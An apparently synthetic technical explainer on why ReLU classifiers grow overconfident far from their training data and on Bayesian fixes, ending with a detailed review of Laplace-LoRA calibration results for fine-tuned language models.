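# Do fixes for overconfidence far from the training data carry over to large pretrained transformers?

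## Overconfidence far from the training data, and the fixes found for small networks

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and assigns a probability to each answer on a fixed list. People who rely on a classifier need to know how far to trust an answer. A self-driving car can rely on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and a hospital can pass a doubtful scan to a doctor. Both safeguards work only if the highest probability drops when an input is unlike the training data.

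Around 2020, Matthias Hein, Philipp Hennig and colleagues at the University of Tübingen proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, are overconfident far from their training data because of how they are built. They also proved that several repairs work. Their test cases were small image classifiers. Most large models today are transformers, which have a different design and are far bigger. Developers first train them on huge general collections of text or images, then adapt them to a particular task. It is not obvious that either the flaw or the repairs carry over to transformers.

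### Scores, probabilities and how to grade them

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit of that class. A function called the softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence of a prediction is its largest probability, here 0.67. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the gap g, σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) treats a language model as the same sort of classifier, with the preceding text as the input and the whole vocabulary as the classes.

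A classifier is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. In an example from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They found that the deep image classifiers of the day were not well calibrated, even on familiar kinds of image. A 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy.

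Such gaps are usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we group predictions into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by bin size. Suppose 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have confidence 0.6 and 60 are right. The differences are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the ECE is 5%. A useless model can still have a low ECE. For example, if two classes are equally common, a classifier that always returns 0.5 has an ECE of 0.

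Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is less likely to give a misleadingly good score. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, 0.5 contributes 0.69, and 0.01 contributes 4.61, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

Both measures need a correct answer to compare with, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a source other than the training data, often has none. For example, no digit is the correct label for a photograph of a shoe. For such inputs, researchers test whether a strangeness score, often 1 minus the confidence, separates them from familiar ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly drawn familiar one, with ties counting half. If three familiar inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and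 two OOD inputs have scores of 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that familiar inputs nearly always get higher strangeness scores than OOD ones.

FPR95 is closer to how someone would use a detector. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. If 300 of 1,000 OOD inputs pass at that threshold, FPR95 is 30%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and count the familiar inputs wrongly rejected. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

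### Why confidence tends to 1 along a ray

A ReLU unit computes max(0, t), so it passes on a positive input (the unit is "on") and outputs zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). The rest of a ReLU network only takes weighted sums and adds constants. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network therefore reduces to a single affine map f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend on the pattern. Each pattern holds on a flat-sided, convex region of the input space, and N units allow at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. This makes the network piecewise affine, and it remains so with convolutions, skip connections and max pooling.

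Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to work out what happens under ray scaling, which multiplies an input x by an ever larger number δ so that δx moves away from the origin along a ray. Because the regions are convex, a ray that leaves one can never return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one, where the network is a single affine function. Logit k then equals δ(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The lead of the class with the largest slope v_k·x over each other class grows linearly with δ, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

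The theorem requires only that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. Two classes can still tie for the steepest line, but only along a set of directions with measure zero, so the result covers "almost any" input rather than every input.

Confidence can approach 1 quickly as δ grows. Suppose the gap between two logits in the last region is 0.5δ. At δ = 1 the confidence is σ(0.5) = 0.62, at δ = 10 it is σ(5) = 0.993, and at δ = 20 it passes 0.9999. The network has learned nothing about the region around δ = 20 that could justify this confidence. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one fixed positive number, which changes the slope from 0.5 to another positive value, so the confidence still approaches 1.

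Real networks behave as the theorem predicts, and the scaling needed is small. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by growing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values have a maximum, and the theorem covers only unbounded inputs. But when the researchers pushed the noise back into the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% in nearly every trial.

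The CIFAR-10 network was also overconfident on ordinary unfamiliar photographs, which the ray argument does not explain. Its mean confidence was 0.80 on house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. That is well below 1, but still far too high for pictures that belong to none of its classes (the FPR95 was 78%). The theorem describes inputs at extreme distances, so errors on plausible inputs from the wrong source need separate evidence, and a fix for one problem may not help with the other.

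Hein and colleagues tried to remove the overconfidence through training. Their method adds noise images to the training set, searches around each one for the nearby variant with the highest confidence, and penalises that confidence. It worked very well on some OOD sets. For example, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.856 before and 0.852 after. The ray result also still held, because the network was still piecewise affine. The median factor for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so the network still became overconfident, but farther along the ray.

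Averaging several networks does not fix this either. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves, under similar assumptions, that common uncertainty measures for sets of ReLU classifiers also converge to fixed values as inputs move farther from the data.

Some classifiers avoid this flaw. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which build each logit from bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. ReLU networks are overconfident there because their logits keep growing. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem does not automatically extend to smooth units such as GELU, a rounded relative of ReLU. The outputs of the GELU network they measured diverged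 on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

### A Gaussian over the weights

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, that best fits the training data subject to a penalty on large weights from a prior or weight decay. Many other sets would fit the data almost as well, but they may give very different predictions for inputs far from it. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages their predictions, which makes the result less confident where plausible weights give different predictions.

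Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two classes, applying this treatment to the last layer alone is enough to bring the limit of the confidence far from the training data below 1. The features φ are the vector that the network computes just before its last linear layer, and that layer's weights follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Two classes need only one logit, which is then also Gaussian, with mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ.

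The prediction is the average of σ(logit) over that Gaussian, an integral without a closed form. An approximation from the early 1990s replaces σ(t) with a curve that nearly coincides with it, Φ(√(π/8)·t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The new integral has an exact answer. Turning Φ back into σ at the end gives a probability of σ(z), with

z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v)

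This is the probit formula. When the variance v is 0, it returns the ordinary prediction. A larger v moves z towards 0 and the confidence towards one half, but z keeps the same sign as m, so the predicted label doesn't change. Applying the formula to a trained network therefore doesn't reduce its accuracy, provided the mean is at the trained weights.

Along a ray, the features eventually grow in proportion to δ. The mean m grows at the same rate, and v grows like δ² because it is quadratic in the features. Under the square root that becomes δ again. Numerator and denominator keep pace with each other, and z settles at a finite value. The theorem puts a ceiling on the resulting confidence:

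limit ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min) )

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction about which the weights are least uncertain.

Kristiadi and colleagues also proved a theorem for a Gaussian over all the weights. They approximate the logit as linear in the weights around the mean weights, so the variance becomes dᵀΣd, where d is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. This gradient also grows like δ, so the growth cancels as before. The ceiling is then σ(‖u‖ / (s_min(J)·√((π/8)·λ_min))), where u is the slope of the logit in the last region, J holds the derivatives of u with respect to the weights, and s_min(J) is the smallest singular value of J.

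If the earlier example, with mean 0.5δ, has a variance of 0.25δ², the formula gives z = 0.48 and a confidence of 0.62 at δ = 1, about the same as with a single set of weights. At δ = 10 the confidence is 0.82, compared with 0.993 for the single set. As δ grows, z approaches 0.5/√((π/8)·0.25) ≈ 1.60, and the confidence levels off near 0.83.

On a two-class problem, 0.83 is still fairly high confidence for an input far from the training data, where the ideal is 0.5. The limit misses this ideal because it depends only on the ratio between the growth rates of the mean and the standard deviation, both 0.5 per unit of δ in the example. If the standard deviation had grown at 0.05, z would have levelled off near 16 and the confidence at about 0.9999999, which also satisfies the theorem. A limit below 1 is mathematically different from a limit of 1, but how much the difference matters in practice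 depends entirely on the covariance.

The covariance usually comes from a Laplace approximation, which takes the trained weights as the mean and sets Σ to the inverse of H + I/σ₀², where H is the curvature of the training loss at those weights, I is the identity matrix, and σ₀² is the variance of the prior. Where the loss curves sharply, the data constrain the weights tightly and the variance is small. The main setting to tune is the prior precision, 1/σ₀². As σ₀² shrinks to zero, the method returns the original overconfident network. Raising σ₀² lowers confidence everywhere, on familiar inputs as well as distant ones. Held-out familiar data contain no distant points, so their likelihood is a poor guide for choosing σ₀². Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also rewarded high uncertainty on images of uniform noise.

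They then tested on uniform noise, scaled up by a factor of 100. Across four two-class tasks, the original networks' average confidence on this noise was between 98.8% and 100%. The last-layer Laplace approximation lowered it to between 50.6% and 67.5%. Because similar noise had helped to tune the approximation, the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for performance on unseen kinds of input. The approximation also lowered confidence near the training data, from an average of 96% to 76% on ordinary test images from the CIFAR-10 pair.

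With more than two classes the theorem no longer applies, and the results vary more than the paper's text suggests. At a scale of 2,000, the last-layer method cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise from 98.7% to 17.4%, not far from the ideal of 10%. On MNIST it failed, with confidence still at 99.9% and an AUROC of 9.6%. A Laplace approximation over all layers did much better on MNIST, with confidence of 55.6% and an AUROC of 97.3%, but it took 151 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 seconds for the plain network.

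### Reaching one half

If the standard deviation and the mean grow at the same rate, one remedy is to make the variance grow faster than δ². Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) do this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding infinitely many ReLU units that need no training.

In one dimension, the construction places ReLU units along the line with their kinks at regular intervals and gives each unit a random weight with mean zero. At a point x, a unit with its kink at c < x outputs x − c, so it contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². With finitely many units, as in any finite Bayesian ReLU network, x eventually passes the last kink. From then on, the variance is a sum of a fixed number of squares, which grows quadratically. If the kinks continue forever, moving outward keeps switching on new units. The sum then becomes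 an integral of (x − c)² over c from 0 to x, which equals x³/3, so the variance grows cubically.

In the limit of infinitely many units, these random functions form a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, with mean zero. Kristiadi and colleagues mirror it to cover both sides of the origin, average it over the input dimensions and add it to the output of an already trained Bayesian network. This leaves the network's mean output unchanged. The added variance is tiny near the origin, so if the data are centred there, the method makes little difference to familiar inputs. Far from the origin, the cubic term dominates and z shrinks like 1/√δ. The resulting theorem states that confidence tends to exactly 1/C for any number of classes C, though the proof relies on the linear approximation of the network and a multi-class version of the probit formula.

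The table continues the example, with an extra variance of 0.01δ³ in the last column.

| Scale δ | Single set of weights | Variance 0.25δ² | Variance 0.25δ² + 0.01δ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Confidence falls slowly to one half in this example because the cubic term is small. In the experiments, it reached the uniform level at modest scales. Gains on realistic OOD images were smaller, and the researchers got them only by applying the cubic variance to the network's hidden layers as well as its input, because an unfamiliar photograph is seldom far from the training photographs in raw pixels. Averaged over five OOD sets, FPR95 for CIFAR-10 was 38.9% with the plain network, 29.8% with the last-layer Laplace approximation and 24.2% with the extension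 in its best setting. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 72.2%, 69.5% and 63.0%. So despite its perfect guarantee at infinity, the extension still failed to flag more than half of the unfamiliar images on the harder task. The setting that detected the most unfamiliar images also made calibration on familiar data slightly worse.

A later fix, which does not use Bayesian methods, comes from Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024). In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, they give the network an extra class that stands for "none of the above". Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features. In a ReLU network, ordinary logits grow linearly along a ray while the extra one grows quadratically, so the extra class has the largest logit far from the data. The squaring only helps at great distances. For OOD inputs closer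 to the training data, the method relies on example outliers during training, and its performance there presumably depends on how well those examples were chosen.

### Pretrained transformers

Developers train a large model in at least two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large, varied corpus, and a vision model learns from a very large collection of images. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, perhaps a few thousand questions with answers. An input can therefore be unlike the fine-tuning data but familiar from pretraining. For example, a medical question is OOD for a model fine-tuned on primary-school science, even though its pretraining data may have included thousands of medical pages. Unless stated otherwise, OOD for a fine-tuned model means unlike the fine-tuning data.

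Updating every weight for every task takes a lot of compute and memory, so many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze a pretrained weight matrix W and add a trainable product BA to it, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin dimension is 8, then W has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536. Bayesian methods can then use a distribution over the adapter weights, which is far more manageable than one over billions of pretrained weights.

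The transformer itself is, in the words of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard architecture for large language models. It cuts its input into tokens: words or fragments of words for text, small square patches for images. Each token starts as a vector of numbers, and the layers revise that vector by adding to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at each layer as

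new vector = old vector + attention term + feed-forward term

The running total is called the residual stream. The attention term moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes weights, which sum to 1, over the tokens that token can attend to, and uses them to take a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. The feed-forward term processes each token separately and is the part of a transformer most like the small networks in the theorems.

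Those networks lack layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation, usually before applying some learned constants. The vector (1, 2, 3, 6) becomes roughly (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), and so does (100, 200, 300, 600). Most recent models use a variant called RMSNorm (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025), which rescales the vector without subtracting the mean. Typical language models normalize before each attention and feed-forward step and once more before the final matrix that produces the logits. This bounds the size of their features, which matters for the argument that logits grow forever. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, for very wide networks, a single such operation keeps the output bounded at any distance from the training data.

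Researchers disagree about how to keep a fine-tuned transformer from being overconfident. Some think developers should add what ordinary training leaves out, either uncertainty about the weights or an output layer that responds to distance from the training data. Others think pretraining on large amounts of varied data already limits overconfidence, and that developers should avoid undoing this effect. A third group thinks developers can get most of the benefit of the elaborate methods, with the least computation, by fitting one number, the temperature, on held-out data.

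## The case for a Laplace approximation over low-rank adapters

*Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which brought the Laplace approximation to large language models by applying it only to the low-rank adapters. Nearly all later work on Bayesian adapters has reused the paper's tests, as Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues note in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026).

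Most earlier Bayesian work on language models dealt with pretraining, where Yang and colleagues see little to gain because the training set is huge and the resulting models are already fairly well calibrated. They see more to gain in fine-tuning, where a developer may have only a few hundred examples, which leave much more doubt about the right weights. The paper cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found good calibration after pretraining and poor calibration after further training to follow instructions. Fine-tuning also takes far less computation than pretraining, so a developer has more room to add to it.

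Pretrained models are poorly calibrated on some tasks, although the premise that they are fairly well calibrated is still common, and *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also starts from it. In tests by Samplawski and colleagues, a Qwen3 model got 51.1% of two-option Winogrande questions right before fine-tuning, which is roughly chance, with an NLL of 1.66. Assigning 50% to each option would have given an NLL of 0.69, so the model was already badly overconfident on a task it could not do. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 76.0% but also raised its NLL to 2.61. The emphasis on small datasets has better support. When the same researchers varied the size of the Winogrande training set, Bayesian methods gave better-calibrated predictions than ordinary fine-tuning on the small sets, and the difference faded as the sets grew.

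Whether the Gaussian is feasible depends on the size of the adapter. Yang and colleagues give about 6 million weights for Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, at rank 8, but a direct count gives 4.48 million. They adapt two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices (the "query" and "value" matrices of the attention step) in each of 32 layers, and each adapter has 65,536 weights, which makes 4.19 million. The adapter on the output layer, which maps 4,096 features to 32,000 tokens, adds 0.29 million. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) gives the same total.

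Either figure is less than 0.1% of the model's weights. A full covariance matrix for 4.48 million weights would still have about 20 trillion entries, which would take up 80 terabytes at four bytes each. Restricting the Gaussian to the adapter is therefore the first of several approximations.

### From a trained adapter to a spread of answers

Laplace-LoRA begins with ordinary LoRA training, so a developer can apply the rest of the method to an existing adapter. The model reads a question with lettered options, and the logits of the possible next tokens A, B, C and D serve as the class logits. Training adjusts the adapter to raise the probability of the right letter and ends with one set of adapter weights, θ̂.

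The second stage places a Gaussian prior over the adapter weights, with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight, where λ is the prior precision. The approximate posterior is then a Gaussian centred at θ̂ with covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

This is the Laplace approximation of the small networks, with the Fisher matrix F in place of the exact curvature H:

F = Σₙ E[ ∇log p(y|xₙ) · ∇log p(y|xₙ)ᵀ ]

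For each training question xₙ, we take every possible answer y, compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the adapter weights, and multiply that gradient by its own transpose. The expectation averages the results over the answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Exact curvature can be negative in some directions, which would make the covariance meaningless, while F never has this problem. (The formula printed by Yang and colleagues lacks the logarithm; *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives it in full.)

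F is large where a small change in the weights would noticeably alter the predictions on the training questions. With two options, each question contributes p(1 − p) times a matrix built from the gradient of the logit gap, where p is the probability the model gives one of the options. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. An adapter that has memorised its training questions therefore has a small F, so the spread of the posterior depends heavily on λ.

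To make F manageable, Yang and colleagues ignore all dependence between matrices and treat A and B, the two thin matrices of each adapter, as separate layers. A is 8 by 4,096 and has 32,768 weights, so its block of F has about 1.07 billion entries. They approximate this block by a Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by a full copy of another. One factor, 4,096 by 4,096, summarises the inputs to A, and the other, 8 by 8, summarises the gradients at its output. For B, the input factor is 8 by 8 and the gradient factor is 4,096 by 4,096.

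The two factors need 16.8 million numbers, as many as the frozen weight matrix contains. Storing both factors for all 128 thin matrices in the attention layers would take 2.1 billion numbers and eliminate LoRA's memory advantage. The researchers therefore store the large factor as SSᵀ, where S has 4,096 rows and only 10 columns. They build S by adding each new input or gradient vector as an eleventh column, then using a singular value decomposition to keep only the ten most important directions. They never have to hold the full large factor in memory, and S contains 40,960 numbers.

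With F in this form, the variance of a logit is its prior variance minus a reduction for whatever the training data constrain. Directions missing from S get no reduction, so this shortcut tends to overestimate uncertainty.

### Averaging over the answers

The third stage turns uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about answers. Yang and colleagues approximate the logits as linear in the adapter weights near θ̂:

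f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ̂(x) + J(θ − θ̂)

Each row of J is the gradient of one option's logit with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the logits for a question are Gaussian with mean f_θ̂(x) and covariance Λ = JΣJᵀ. For a question with four options, Λ is only a 4 by 4 matrix.

The method draws many sets of logits from this Gaussian, applies the softmax to each set, and averages the results to get the final probabilities. Suppose the trained adapter gives option A a logit 4 higher than option B's, for a confidence of 0.98. If three draws give gaps of 11, 4 and −3, the probabilities of A are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.05, which average 0.68. Drawing samples takes little compute because the network doesn't have to run again.

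The probit formula would avoid sampling, but its usual extension to several classes ignores the covariances between logits. If two logits each have a variance of 30 and their covariance is 29, the difference between them has a variance of only 2. Ignoring the covariance would raise that to 60 and lower the confidence far too much. In a comparison on Llama-2-7B, sampling with the full covariance gave the highest accuracy and one of the lowest NLLs, while the methods that ignored covariances were sometimes clearly worse. With more than two options, averaging can change which answer is most probable, so accuracy may change slightly.

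### Choosing the prior precision without held-out data

Someone still has to choose λ, and the usual way is to try several values on a validation set. That is expensive when data are scarce. The small Winogrande training set has 640 questions, and setting aside a fifth would cost 128 of them. Yang and colleagues instead maximise the model evidence, the probability of the training answers averaged over all the adapter weights that the prior allows. Under the Laplace approximation, its logarithm is

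log p(training answers | θ̂) − ½λ‖θ̂‖² − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + hᵢ/λ)

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of F. The first term doesn't depend on λ. The second penalises a large λ, under which weights as big as those in θ̂ would be improbable. The third penalises a small λ, under which the prior spreads its probability over many settings that fit the training data badly. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point

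λ = γ / ‖θ̂‖², with γ = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ)

Each direction in weight space adds almost 1 to γ if the data determine it well and almost 0 if they don't, so γ is roughly the number of directions the data determine well. In practice, the researchers take 100 gradient steps on λ.

This calculation does not measure calibration. It also assumes that θ̂ is the peak of the posterior, which would require training with a weight penalty that matches the prior. Yang and colleagues trained with a weight decay of zero, so their "MAP" weights are a maximum-likelihood fit, and λ is introduced only after training.

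### Results on six question-answering tasks

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B and six sets of commonsense and science questions. The small and medium versions of Winogrande contain sentences to complete with one of two options. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school-level science questions, mostly with four options, and BoolQ contains true-or-false questions about a passage. The researchers stopped training after 5,000 steps, with four questions per step, and chose λ using only the training data. The table compares the plain fine-tuned model with two versions of Laplace-LoRA, one that applies the Laplace approximation only to the output layer's adapter and one that applies it to all adapters.

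| Task (training questions) | ECE, plain | ECE, last layer | ECE, all layers | NLL, plain | NLL, last layer | NLL, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small (640) | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge (1,120) | 31.0 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy (2,250) | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande, medium (2,560) | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
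| OpenBookQA (4,960) | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ (9,430) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The plain model was severely overconfident on the smallest sets. On small Winogrande it answered 67.4% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 31.2%, which puts its average confidence near 99%. Its NLL of 3.15 was more than four times what it would have been if the model had given each answer a 50% probability. By step 5,000 the model had gone through the 640 training questions about 31 times. It had gone through BoolQ's training set only about twice, and there it was close to calibrated.

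Laplace-LoRA over all adapters cut the ECE on small Winogrande to 2.1% and the NLL to 0.60, with accuracy almost unchanged at 67.3%. The largest change in accuracy on any task was a drop of one point, on ARC-Challenge. Other common methods lowered the ECE much less. An ensemble of three separately trained adapters, which takes three times as much training, still had an ECE of 24.7% on small Winogrande, and leaving dropout (randomly switching off units) on at test time gave 29.4%. Another method beat Laplace-LoRA only on BoolQ, where averaging the last three saved checkpoints gave a slightly lower ECE of 1.2%.

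On small and medium Winogrande, most of Laplace-LoRA's improvement over the plain model comes from lowering confidence on every question by about the right amount, rather than from telling hard questions from easy ones. A model that gave the same answers as Laplace-LoRA on small Winogrande, but with a confidence of 67.3% in every one, would have an NLL of 0.63, barely worse than Laplace-LoRA's 0.60. On medium Winogrande, a constant confidence of 73.4% would give 0.58, which is better than Laplace-LoRA's 0.63. Lowering confidence by the right amount without held-out data is still an achievement, because nobody would know the figure of 67.3% in advance. But the comparison also suggests why temperature scaling, which does need held-out data, is a serious competitor.

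### When the evidence overshoots

The choice of λ didn't always work so well on other models. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, another open language model, and describe the results as a sign of robustness. NLL improved on or matched the best alternative on every task, but ECE rose from 8.5% to 21.6% on ARC-Easy and from 16.1% to 21.8% on ARC-Challenge. The model got 89.4% of the ARC-Easy questions right, so overconfidence could account for at most 10.6 points of the 21.6% ECE, and the rest has to be underconfidence.

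Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues found a more extreme version of this when they ran the original code on Qwen2.5-7B. Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE from 20.1% to 13.3% on small Winogrande and from 6.4% to 1.9% on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge, it raised the ECE from 10.1% to 37.9% and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 85.3%. The plain Qwen model was much more accurate than Llama-2 on these questions, so it had less overconfidence to remove, and Laplace-LoRA lowered its confidence far too much.

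Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, tested the evidence rule directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, on sets of 64 to 4,096 examples, and compared results using the λ chosen by the evidence with those from the plain fine-tuned weights. With 64 examples of film-review sentiment, the evidence rule improved NLL from 0.94 to 0.64 but worsened ECE from 10.5% to 35.3%. On AG News, where the task is to identify a news story's topic, accuracy with 64 examples fell from 85.5% to 39.8%. With 4,096 examples, accuracy was equal and NLL was better than for the plain weights, but ECE was still worse (14.5% against 6.4%).

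The balance equation λ = γ/‖θ̂‖² offers a likely explanation. With few examples, the data determine few parameter directions, so γ is small. But ‖θ̂‖² remains sizeable because it includes the random initial values of the LoRA matrix A, and without weight decay nothing shrinks them towards zero. The resulting λ is small, which makes the posterior very wide. If this is right, the rule is least reliable for the smallest datasets, where avoiding a validation set is most useful. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues propose setting λ before fine-tuning instead.

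### Is the last layer enough?

Kristiadi and colleagues had argued that being Bayesian "just a bit", in the last layer, fixes overconfidence in ReLU networks. The table above seems to count against that idea. On small Winogrande, ECE was 22.8% with the last-layer version and 2.1% with all adapters, and on the three largest training sets the last-layer version hardly changed anything. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its ECE was 8.0% for the plain model, 7.6% with the last layer and 2.1% with all layers.

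To find out why, Yang and colleagues measured how much each part of the adapter contributed to the spread of the logits. In the all-layer version, almost all of the spread came from the earlier layers. When they fitted a Gaussian to the last layer alone and chose λ by the model evidence, the spread was far smaller, too small to offset the overconfidence.

Results were very different when the researchers held out a fifth of the training data and chose the λ that gave the held-out data the highest likelihood. On small Winogrande, the last-layer version had an ECE of 11.6% and an NLL of 0.68, compared with 7.8% and 0.66 for the all-layer version. On ARC-Challenge and medium Winogrande, the last-layer version had a slightly lower ECE. A small enough λ can make even one layer produce the variance needed to fit the held-out answers. Yang and colleagues object that this puts the uncertainty in the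 wrong place, since a Bayesian treatment of the whole adapter finds little uncertainty in the last layer. That may not matter much to a developer who only wants calibrated answers on familiar questions.

None of this contradicts the theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues, which concerns only inputs far from the data and allows confidence there to approach a limit very close to 1. In practice, though, a Gaussian over the last layer does not supply enough uncertainty by itself. Setting its size requires outside information, which came from held-out answers here and from noise images in the original experiments.

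A weaker version of the "just a bit" claim holds: applying the Laplace approximation to only some layers can work well, as long as they include layers where the uncertainty is. On small Winogrande, applying it to 8 of the 32 layers gave an ECE of 6.4% and an NLL of 0.63, most of the way to the result with all 32. With 16 layers, the figures were 2.8% and 0.61. On medium Winogrande, using 16 layers gave a lower ECE than using all 32 (5.8% against 7.4%).

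### A cheaper covariance, and the cost of fitting

The Kronecker factors are the most complicated part of the method. A diagonal Fisher matrix avoids them by keeping one number per weight and ignoring all correlations between weights. Yang and colleagues tried it on the same six tasks, again choosing λ by the evidence. It reduced ECE on both versions of Winogrande, from 31.2% to 11.6% and from 23.0% to 6.6%, but was unreliable on the other tasks. On BoolQ, ECE rose from 4.0% to 17.0% and NLL from 0.35 to 0.44. On ARC-Easy, ECE rose from 13.4% to 16.6% and accuracy fell by about two points.

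The researchers conclude that modelling correlations between weights is important, but their results with held-out data make this less clear. When they chose λ on a validation set, the diagonal version had an ECE of 6.9% and an NLL of 0.66 on small Winogrande, at least as good as the Kronecker version's 7.8% and 0.66, and it was close on the other tasks. The diagonal matrix can therefore produce a usable spread of answers. But it is a poor basis for computing the evidence, so the Kronecker factors are useful mainly when there is no validation set.

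Fitting the approximation also adds little memory or training time. For Llama-2-7B, it raised the peak memory of LoRA training by about 1 to 5%, for example from 8.34 to 8.43 gigabytes on small Winogrande and from 10.48 to 10.93 on BoolQ. Training time rose by 2 to 14%, but the researchers computed the factors ten times, once every thousand steps, to plot results throughout training. They estimate that computing them once would add around 1%. Prediction, however, takes far more memory than simply running the model, because the method needs the gradient of every option's logit for every new question.

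## Other ways to put a distribution over adapter weights

Laplace-LoRA needs gradients at prediction time, which limits the size of model it can handle. When Samplawski and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU, even with 8-bit weights and one question at a time. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, object to fitting a Gaussian after training, because if training ends at a poor set of weights, the Gaussian can only spread out around them.

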